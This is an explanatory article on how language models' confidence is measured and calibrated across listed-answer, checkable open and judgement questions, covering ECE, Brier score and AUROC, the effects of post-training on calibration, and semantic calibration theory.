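# Calibration and self-correction of language models on finite and open-ended questions

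## Confidence, calibration, self-correction and three kinds of question

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) for a given text. It writes an answer by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. A model's confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is right, expressed either in words or through its output probabilities. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In self-correction, a model revises its own answer. How well a model does at calibration and self-correction, and how each can be measured, depends on the kind of question.

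### Three kinds of question

A listed-answer question shows a small set of options, one of which is correct. For example, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked models who the first president of the United States was and gave them three lettered options: Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson. A checkable open question shows no options, so the model must produce the answer itself, which a grader can then mark right or wrong. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example "What is the capital of France?" A judgement question has no single correct answer, and competent people differ on it. One example is a request to rate how helpful a chatbot's reply is. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*,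 point out that raters may reasonably disagree about helpfulness because of a reply's length.

Studies commonly divide questions into finite (or closed) and open-ended ones. This division conflates how many answers are possible with whether one of them is correct. The set of answers a model could give to a question is its answer space. An answer space may contain exactly one correct answer or none, whether it is small or vast.

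Researchers test models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest in which every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, according to the Mathematical Association of America. The answer space is finite, but the problem does not list the possible answers, and a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 4 on a four-option question. The model has to work out the answer, so an AIME problem is a checkable open question. Like listed options, though, integers can be compared without deciding whether two wordings mean the same thing.

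A rating from 1 to 10 has a hundredth as many possible answers, and the question lists them, but there is no correct answer. The same can be true of a yes-or-no question. Whether a text is toxic may depend on the cultural context, so Guerdan and colleagues allow for items on which both "yes" and "no" are reasonable ratings. The question about France, in contrast, has one right answer, which a model can word in unlimited ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris".

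Some checkable questions have several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two questions about headaches. The question of what the active ingredient in Tylenol is has one right answer, acetaminophen, but the question of which over-the-counter drug to take for a headache can be answered with acetaminophen or ibuprofen. The second question is still checkable because a grader can mark each reply. Some questions have so many right answers that a correct reply shows little knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of naming a composite integer between 1 and 100, which a random pick gets right about three times in four.

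| Question | Possible answers | Options shown | Correct answer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US president, with three lettered names | 3 | Yes | One | Listed-answer |
| AIME problem | 1,000 | No | One | Checkable open |
| Capital of France | Unlimited wordings | No | One | Checkable open |
| A drug for a headache | Unlimited wordings | No | Several | Checkable open |
| Helpfulness of a reply, from 1 to 10 | 10 | Yes | None | Judgement |
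| Advice on a moral dilemma | Unlimited wordings | No | None | Judgement |

The literature does not use these three kinds consistently. Wang, Ni and colleagues sort benchmarks by answer space and by number of correct answers, but their own benchmark includes only questions with objectively verifiable answers, which excludes judgement questions. Moral dilemmas, which *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) describes as conflicts between ethical frames without a clear moral answer, have a separate, smaller literature. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about medical images, describes even the line between closed and open questions as undefined or ambiguous across benchmarks. One benchmark labels "Which organ is abnormal, heart or lung?" as closed, while another leaves questions of the same form unlabelled.

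### Measuring calibration

The standard definition comes from work on image and document classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be right. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Perfect calibration then means

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

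No finite test can establish this exactly, since confidence can take any value and few answers share the same one. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the share of right answers with the mean confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

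Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in answer $i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer received more confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

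Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which seven are right, and ten at 60%, of which six are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 for the 90% group and zero for the 60% group. Each group has half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. For the Brier score, the seven right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the three wrong ones 0.81 each. At 60%, the six right answers contribute 0.16 each and the four wrong ones 0.36 each. The sum is 4.90, and dividing by 20 gives 0.245. The AUROC is only about 0.55, because the model gave many wrong answers at least as much confidence as right ones.

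Replacing every confidence with 65%, the share of the twenty answers that are right, lowers the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.2275, both better than with the original confidences. The model is now calibrated, but the AUROC is 0.50, so its confidences give a reader no way to pick out the seven wrong answers. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) makes the general point that a model that always outputs the average is calibrated by definition.

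Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers to each. A constant confidence of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. A second estimator reported the true success rate on each question and ignored the answer given, so it assigned the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. It still scored fairly well, with an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

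AUROC has the opposite limitation, since it measures separation but not calibration. If a model gave 30% to each of the thirteen right answers above and 20% to each of the seven wrong ones, its AUROC would be a perfect 1 and its ECE 0.525. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation, but it doesn't show which one is responsible for a poor score. *CALIBER* (2026), on confidence before and after reasoning, therefore reports all three measures.

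Comparisons between models need more care, because accuracy itself affects the scores. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$. Its ECE is $|a - q|$ and its Brier score is $q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$. If two models put 90% on everything, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10 and their Brier scores 0.33 and 0.17, although they assign confidence in exactly the same way. Real data show the effect too, with a correlation of −0.67 between the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE across 40 comparisons of model pairs. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, the ranking often reversed. However, when *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence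 of 15 frontier models with the Brier score, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

A low overall ECE can also hide poor calibration on some kinds of request. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that return decisions of fixed types, reports that one model had an ECE of 0.045 on all Portuguese requests but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Part of that difference is an artefact, since ECE tends to be too high in small groups. ECEs from different papers may also not be comparable, because the calculation varies. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each of ten bins and, for multiple choice, counted only the most likely option. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used ten bins of equal width and scored all four options of each question.

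All these formulas use a confidence and a mark of right or wrong for each answer. AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, not their values, but it still needs the mark. Answers to judgement questions have no such mark, so calibration on them requires another target, such as the distribution of ratings that people give.

### Four ways to read confidence

When a question has lettered options, researchers can read a model's confidence directly from its output probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 disciplines, by taking the probability of each of the letters A to D at the point where the answer is due. The whole answer is one token, so the token's probability is the probability of the answer. In free text, the model divides its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and every other wording, so the probability of any one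 string understates the probability of the answer. Kadavath and colleagues make the same point with "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Many commercial services also do not reveal the probabilities.

A stated percentage avoids that obstacle, because the model writes its confidence as text. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), an early study of the method, used prompts containing solved arithmetic problems, with a line such as "Confidence: 59%" after each answer, and left the last percentage for the model to fill in. Words can replace the number, but they are imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people used or understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Researchers who ask for words must therefore decide how to convert them to numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered seven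 expressions from "very low" to "very high" and assigned them evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

A researcher can estimate a model's confidence from agreement among repeated samples, without output probabilities or a statement of confidence from the model. The researcher asks the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence. If 14 of 20 samples amount to "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 70%. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, stress that this share measures agreement, not correctness, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. They also find that the share has a small upward bias, because the most common answer in a limited number of samples has, on average, benefited from chance. They counter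 this by choosing the answer on one half of the samples and measuring its share on the other half.

When a question has several right answers, agreement between samples underestimates how likely an answer is to be right. In the headache example of Wang, Ni and colleagues, 18 of 20 samples are right, but twelve name ibuprofen and six name acetaminophen, so acetaminophen receives a confidence of 30%. In their tests of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, accuracy rose from 48% to 62% as the number of correct answers per question went from one to six, while confidence by agreement fell from 51% to 36%.

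The remaining method asks the model another question. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model the original question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and took the probability of "(A)" as the confidence, which they call P(True). This turns a checkable open question into a listed-answer question with two options, so the confidence is again the probability of a single token.

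These readings can differ widely for the same model, so a claim that a model is well or badly calibrated is incomplete unless it names the method of reading. Llama 3.1 70B got 48% of Wang, Ni and colleagues' single-answer questions right. Its mean confidence on them was 95% as a stated percentage, 79% as P(True), 78% from the probabilities of the answer's tokens and 51% by agreement. Agreement does not always give the best result. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.52 with stated percentages and 0.20 with agreement, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.20 with stated percentages and 0.35 with agreement.

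The readings also differ in what they describe. P(True) applies to one answer, whereas agreement describes the spread of the model's answers to a question. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish between the chance that a given answer is right and the chance that the model solves the question when it answers afresh. Suppose a model is right in 60% of its samples on some question and always reports 60% confidence. Its squared error is 0 if the report is scored as an estimate of its success rate, but its expected Brier score is 0.24 if the report is scored as a forecast of whether each answer is right. The difference between the two scores is always the variance of correctness across samples, here 0.6 × 0.4.

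### Training and revision

A base model is trained only to predict text. A post-trained model, such as those behind public chatbots, is a base model trained further to follow instructions, please raters or solve tasks. This further training can distort the output probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues note that training by reward tends to concentrate probability on whatever behaviour receives the most reward.

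In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without new information, for example after being asked only to check its work. External feedback adds information, such as a program's output, a grader's verdict or a user's remark, which may be right or wrong. When answers can be checked, the effect of revision on accuracy depends on how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. On judgement questions, the revised answer has to be compared with a recorded human judgement or a distribution of judgements, and a revision that moves closer to one rater's view may move further from another's.

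## Calibration when the possible answers are listed

Most measurements of calibration in language models come from multiple-choice questions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, give two reasons for using these questions. Nobody has to judge whether a written answer is right, and confidence is clearly defined as the probability the model gives to the option it picks.

### One token per option

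With lettered options each answer is a single token, but the probabilities of the four letters usually sum to less than 1, because the model also gives some probability to other tokens, such as "The" or a line break. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, therefore divide each probability by the sum of the four. If $\pi(j \mid x)$ is the probability of the letter $j$ after question $x$, the confidence in option $j$ is

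$$\hat{p}_j(x) = \frac{\pi(j \mid x)}{\sum_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \pi(k \mid x)}$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.45 to B, 0.15 to the other three letters together and 0.40 to tokens that are not options. The four options total 0.60, so its confidence in B is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found that this division also raised AUROC, a measure of how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, by up to 33% on tasks with a fixed set of labels.

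Models' stated confidences in the listed answers do not add up to 100%, even when only one answer can be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked post-trained models how confident they were in each of four options in turn. The four confidences added up to between 135% and 315% on average, depending on how the question was asked.

### Why next-token prediction rewards calibration

A base model's training loss at each position in a text is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the training text contains many two-option questions that the model cannot tell apart, and the answer is B in 70% of them. If the model gives B the probability $q$ each time, its average loss is

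$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

The expected loss is smallest, at 0.61, when the model reports the actual frequency, $q = 0.7$. Giving B only 50% raises the loss to 0.69, and giving it 99% raises the loss to 1.39, because the loss is then very large in the 30% of cases in which the answer is A.

Xie and colleagues state the general result that the average loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, which measures how far two distributions differ and is zero only when they match. Lowering the loss therefore moves the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the data. This argument covers only text that resembles the training data, so researchers have to test whether a model is calibrated on exam questions.

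### Multiple-choice results from 2022

Kadavath and colleagues ran such a test on base models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests, as well as MMLU and three other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and LogiQA, which was hard for all the models.

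The largest models were well calibrated even on these two, as long as the prompt showed lettered options and the model answered with a letter. Calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's default format, where an option can be several tokens long. Larger models were better calibrated, and including five solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-Bench tasks.

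This result did not hold when Kadavath and colleagues replaced option D in the MMLU questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and confidence in option D became much less reliable, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely. Including twenty solved examples in the prompt did not help.

Their explanation is that a model given concrete options only has to weigh them against each other, whereas "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each of the others is right. But in another of their experiments, the largest model judged single answers from the original options in the true-or-false format of P(True). It was also well calibrated there, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Since it could judge answers one at a time, at least part of the problem seems to lie with the "none of the above" option itself.

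### Base models against post-trained models

These results are for base models, which few people use. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how calibration changes when a base model is made into a chatbot. They tested six open models from three families on MMLU, each in three conditions: the base model, the post-trained model with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat template (the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies). They used the probability of the answer letter as the measure of confidence.

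| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Accuracy, with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | ECE, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
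| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat template added 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Post-training accounts for about five sixths of the total increase in ECE, though the share varied by model. The template raised ECE about as much as post-training did for Llama 3.1 8B, but added almost nothing for Qwen3 4B. In each family, the smaller model's ECE rose roughly twice as much as the larger one's, or more. The Brier score also worsened for all six models, even though they answered more questions correctly.

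Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their ECE covers all four options of each question, but their highest values appear to cover only the chosen answers. A model that always puts 100% on one option and is wrong 42% of the time has an ECE of 0.42 over its chosen answers and 0.21 over all four options. Gemma 3 4B with the chat template was wrong 42% of the time and had an ECE of 0.42. If that ECE covers only chosen answers, the model gave nearly all its probability to whichever option it chose, right or wrong.

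The gap in calibration between the base and post-trained models remained when confidence was measured in other ways. For Gemma 3 27B, the ECE of P(True) rose from 0.04 in the base model to 0.32 in the post-trained model with the template, and the ECE of stated percentages rose from 0.52 to 0.68.

### Why post-training harms calibration

The rewards used in post-training are part of the explanation. Suppose a model answers the same questions, where B is right in 70% of cases, but now earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it answers B with probability $q$, its expected reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$. This is highest at $q = 1$, so the best policy is to answer B every time. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more probable, which pushes the model toward that policy. Xie and colleagues argue that repeated updates turn even a slight advantage of one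 answer into near-certainty.

Xiao and colleagues make a similar argument about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one of which a rater preferred. DPO rewards the model for widening the gap in probability between the two replies, relative to the model it started from, regardless of how probable each reply is. They call the outcome preference collapse. If 60% of people prefer one reply to another, a calibrated model would split its probability 60 to 40, but the trained model gives the preferred reply a much larger share. They propose that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter.

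Xie and colleagues tested their account on Qwen3 4B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. They trained copies of it further on the same data with three methods. Supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on example answers, cut the average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable. Because the data were the same, the result supports the view that the training objective affects how reliable confidence is.

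This result does not show that supervised fine-tuning is harmless in ordinary post-training. The example answers came from the same seven tasks as the test, so matching their frequencies was bound to help. Ordinary instruction data rarely resemble test questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied written factual answers and found that supervised fine-tuning had already narrowed the model's output distribution before preference training pushed wrong answers toward certainty.

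Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, offer an explanation for overconfidence in stated percentages and scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards come from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between replies. Leng and colleagues gave reward models two copies of the same reply, one ending in a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other in a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when raters had rejected the reply. Training a chatbot on such rewards teaches it to express high confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, models gave a broad range of confidence scores before preference training and mostly high ones after it.

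These explanations can all be true, since they concern different stages of training and different readings of confidence. They also imply that changing the reward could change the effect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) supports this with a comparison of reward schemes on mathematics problems. A small Qwen model ended up overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness, but well calibrated when the reward used the Brier score. Test scoring creates the same incentive as a correctness-only reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that guesses blindly on a four-option question instead of saying "I don't know" therefore raises its expected score by a quarter of a point.

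Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Setting the temperature to $T$ means raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At $T = 2.5$, a model that gave 97% to one option and 1% to each of three others would give about 68% to the first and 11% to each of the rest. The options stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. A single temperature works when training has sharpened all the probabilities in a similar way, but Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that this adjustment can't correct.

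### Stated confidence in frontier models

Tests of commercial models in 2026 mostly use stated confidence, and the results range from very good to very poor. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, *BAS* (2026) reports ECEs near zero for frontier and other large models.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues used 200 unpublished four-option questions on mathematics, spatial reasoning, the exact wording of books, and facts that a model could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 and an ECE of 0.069, with 76% of its answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score and 83% accuracy. A human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 and got 71% right. At the other end, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367 and an ECE of 0.344, worse than older Google models. Within each family and generation, the larger model had the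 lower Brier score, which fits the pattern in the open models above.

Models are more overconfident on harder questions. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked models for an answer and a probability from 1 to 100 on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, and several other models were strongly overconfident. On 1,000 ten-option image questions from the MMMU-Pro benchmark, all eight models tested were overconfident on average, with accuracy ranging from 27% to 64%. Claude Sonnet 5 was again comparatively well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.108, but its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 points. For the worst model, the gap was 60 points.

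These results show that a post-trained model can state well-calibrated confidence on some multiple-choice tests. Researchers outside the companies cannot repeat the comparison of base and post-trained versions on these models, so they cannot tell from these results how much calibration the models lost in training.

### What a list hides

A model can have a low ECE on such a test without knowing any of the answers. As Xiao and colleagues note, a model that gives 25% to each of four options and picks one at random has an ECE of zero. Its Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested had worse Brier scores than this, although they answered between 55% and 69% of the questions correctly. Their overconfidence on wrong answers worsened their scores more than their knowledge improved them.

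The options also supply information. Given a list of Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson, someone who knows only that Obama was a recent president and Jackson was a singer can be almost certain that Washington was the first US president. Without the list, they might not be able to name him. High and well-calibrated confidence in a listed answer therefore does not show that a model could have produced it without the list.

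Answer options may give hints unintentionally. One of ffrench-Constant and colleagues' unknowable questions asks for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On such questions, the better models mostly stated 25% confidence, as a pure guesser should, but they were right far more often than that. The human volunteer got 28% right. Perhaps the models picked up on regularities in how the author wrote the wrong options, though the study did not test this.

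Models can also prefer a label regardless of what it stands for. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) measured this in 12 open models by comparing how often each label was right with how often the model chose it. On yes-or-no reading questions, half of which had the answer "yes", the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer about 91% of the time and was right on only 59% of the questions. Bhatt and Ivanova then averaged the model's log-probability for each label over 100 questions, half with the answer "yes", and subtracted that average from the label's log-probability on each remaining question. Accuracy rose to 88%, which means the preference had distorted the model's probabilities on many questions it could otherwise answer.

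This problem is smaller on four-option questions, which most calibration results are based on. On MMLU, the same correction changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by less than one point. Larger and post-trained models generally had weaker label preferences, although post-training increases overconfidence. The corrections have to be recomputed for each model, prompt and dataset. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction to a different model or prompt, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. When they applied one to a different dataset, it did so in 22%.

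### Calibration on parts of a benchmark

Averages over a whole benchmark can hide calibration errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to 100 history answers, of which 80 are right, and to 100 mathematics answers, of which 60 are right. Over all 200 answers, 70% are right, so the ECE is zero, but within each subject the ECE is 0.10.

*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) reports that LLaMA-65B, an open base model from 2023, had a lower ECE on all of MMLU than on most of the 57 subjects taken separately. In one set of five subjects, the combined ECE was 0.02, and each subject's own ECE was higher. Small samples inflate the ECE of single subjects, but the same gap appeared on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the samples are larger. The gap matters in practice because someone asking about virology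 depends on the model's calibration on virology, not across all 57 subjects.

Calibration also varies by language. Zhou and colleagues tested eight model families on MMLU in English and in human translations into 14 other languages. LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages. For Qwen3, whose training text covers 119 languages, the figures were 12.1% and 13.7%. Seven of the eight families were better calibrated in English, so an English benchmark usually overstates how well calibrated a model is in other languages.

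Difficulty affects calibration more consistently. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, reports that the models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. The mix of easy and hard questions in a test can therefore determine whether a model looks overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated.

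## Calibration when the model must produce a checkable answer

When a question lists no options, a model divides its probability among many wordings of the same answer, so the probability of any one wording is lower than the probability of the answer. Longer wordings also tend to get lower probabilities, because each added token multiplies the wording's probability by a number below 1.

A common way to correct an answer's probability for length is to take the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested a version of this on Llama and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024, using MMLU questions with and without their options. When the options were included, the probability of the chosen letter separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in more accurate models. Without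 options, the length-corrected probability predicted correctness poorly, even in the more accurate models.

The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the text that comes before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five small open models had given to questions from four datasets and computed the length-corrected probability of the same answers after different prompts. After the bare question, the mean was 0.149, and the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the mean was 0.732, and the models looked overconfident in all 20. The ranking of the answers by probability also changed, and the average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76.

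### Grouping answers by meaning

The usual remedy is confidence by agreement, which counts replies with the same meaning together even when their wording differs. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A second model reduced each full-sentence reply to a short answer and grouped the answers that meant the same, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA". For mathematics problems, a program extracted the final number or expression. The researchers then marked the largest group's answer right or wrong.

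In their notation, a grouping function $B$ assigns each reply $z$ to question $x$ to one of a finite number of groups. The probability of group $k$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in it, and the confidence is the probability of the largest group:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x), \qquad c(x) = \max_k \pi_x(k)$$

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.35, "It's Paris" with 0.25, "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.10, and names other cities the rest of the time. No single string has a probability above 0.35, but the three answers that mean Paris form a group with a total probability of 0.70, which is the model's confidence in Paris. The model has what Nakkiran and colleagues call semantic calibration if the most probable group is correct on 70% of the questions where its probability is 0.70. Multiple choice is the special case in which each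 group contains one string.

The confidence comes out too low if the second model fails to group two wordings of the same answer, and too high if it groups different answers together. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it needs dozens of replies to each question.

### Why next-token training could calibrate meanings

Base models are trained to predict tokens, so their token probabilities should match the frequencies in the training text. This argument from the previous section covers only tokens, but Nakkiran and colleagues propose a mechanism by which the same training could also calibrate a model over meanings.

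Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on each of a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. A simple adjustment would lower its loss. On each of these questions, multiply the probability of every string in the largest group by the same factor $e^\tau$, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. If $c$ is the original confidence and $a$ the accuracy, the average loss changes by

$$\ln\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\tau$$

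The loss is lowest when the group's new probability equals $a$. Cutting the group's probability from 70% to 60% lowers the loss by about 0.023 per question. If the model had been right on 70% of the questions, any adjustment of this form would have raised the loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over the groups if and only if no such adjustment, with a factor that depends only on the confidence, lowers its average loss. This equivalence holds for every model, grouping function and set of questions, but it does not show that real models meet either condition.

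For that, the theory relies on two conjectures. One is that pretraining, the next-token training of a base model, captures every improvement the model could easily learn. A related theorem is roughly that if small networks can express a set of adjustments, then training slightly larger networks leaves nothing to gain from those adjustments. This theorem makes the conjecture more plausible but does not prove it for language models.

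The other conjecture concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make answers that mean "Paris" less likely overall, it has to change its probabilities from the first token on. To do this, it must be able to predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed, but it doesn't have to identify the correct one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the weaker statement that a small circuit can compute the adjusted next-token probabilities if the probability of ending up in the largest group is available at every point in the reply. The adjustment is then simple to express, but the proof doesn't show that training would find it.

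The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. TruthfulQA probably violates this assumption, because it consists of questions that many people answer wrongly. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised if base models were miscalibrated on it.

### Short answers, chatbots and step-by-step reasoning

The theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it answers immediately. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference training, which do not use the next-token loss. It also gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons step by step, because on a hard problem the model usually cannot predict its final answer before working it out.

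Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests of these predictions on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from grade-school and competition mathematics, trivia, and SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after step-by-step reasoning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they gave short or one-sentence answers, including models with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, whereas calibration improved with size in the 2022 multiple-choice tests of base models. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained only on example answers were better calibrated than a version that also received preference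 training.

Base models that were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on competition problems.

The underconfidence arises partly because the method scores the model's most common answer. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to the right answer 60% of the time on every problem, and its errors are scattered over many different wrong answers. The most common answer is then always correct, so accuracy is 100%, but confidence, the share of replies that give that answer, is only 60%. A user who receives a single random reply gets a right answer 60% of the time, so 60% confidence is calibrated for that reply.

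Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly by giving Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes a small add-on, trained to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration tended to be worse when the add-on's predictions were less accurate. This supports the condition about self-prediction, but the test covered only one model family and one set of mathematics problems.

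Public chatbots are post-trained, and many reason before they answer, so the good results for base models don't carry over to them. Wang, Xiao and colleagues measured agreement among repeated answers from each of five commercial models on SimpleQA, on PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. All five models were badly calibrated on all three benchmarks. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer in 84% of samples on average, but that answer was right on only 48% of the questions.

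### Choosing and scoring an answer on the same samples

Choosing and scoring an answer on the same samples biases agreement upward, and the bias is largest on close questions. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the more common answer's share averages 62% in 10 samples and still about 56% in 50.

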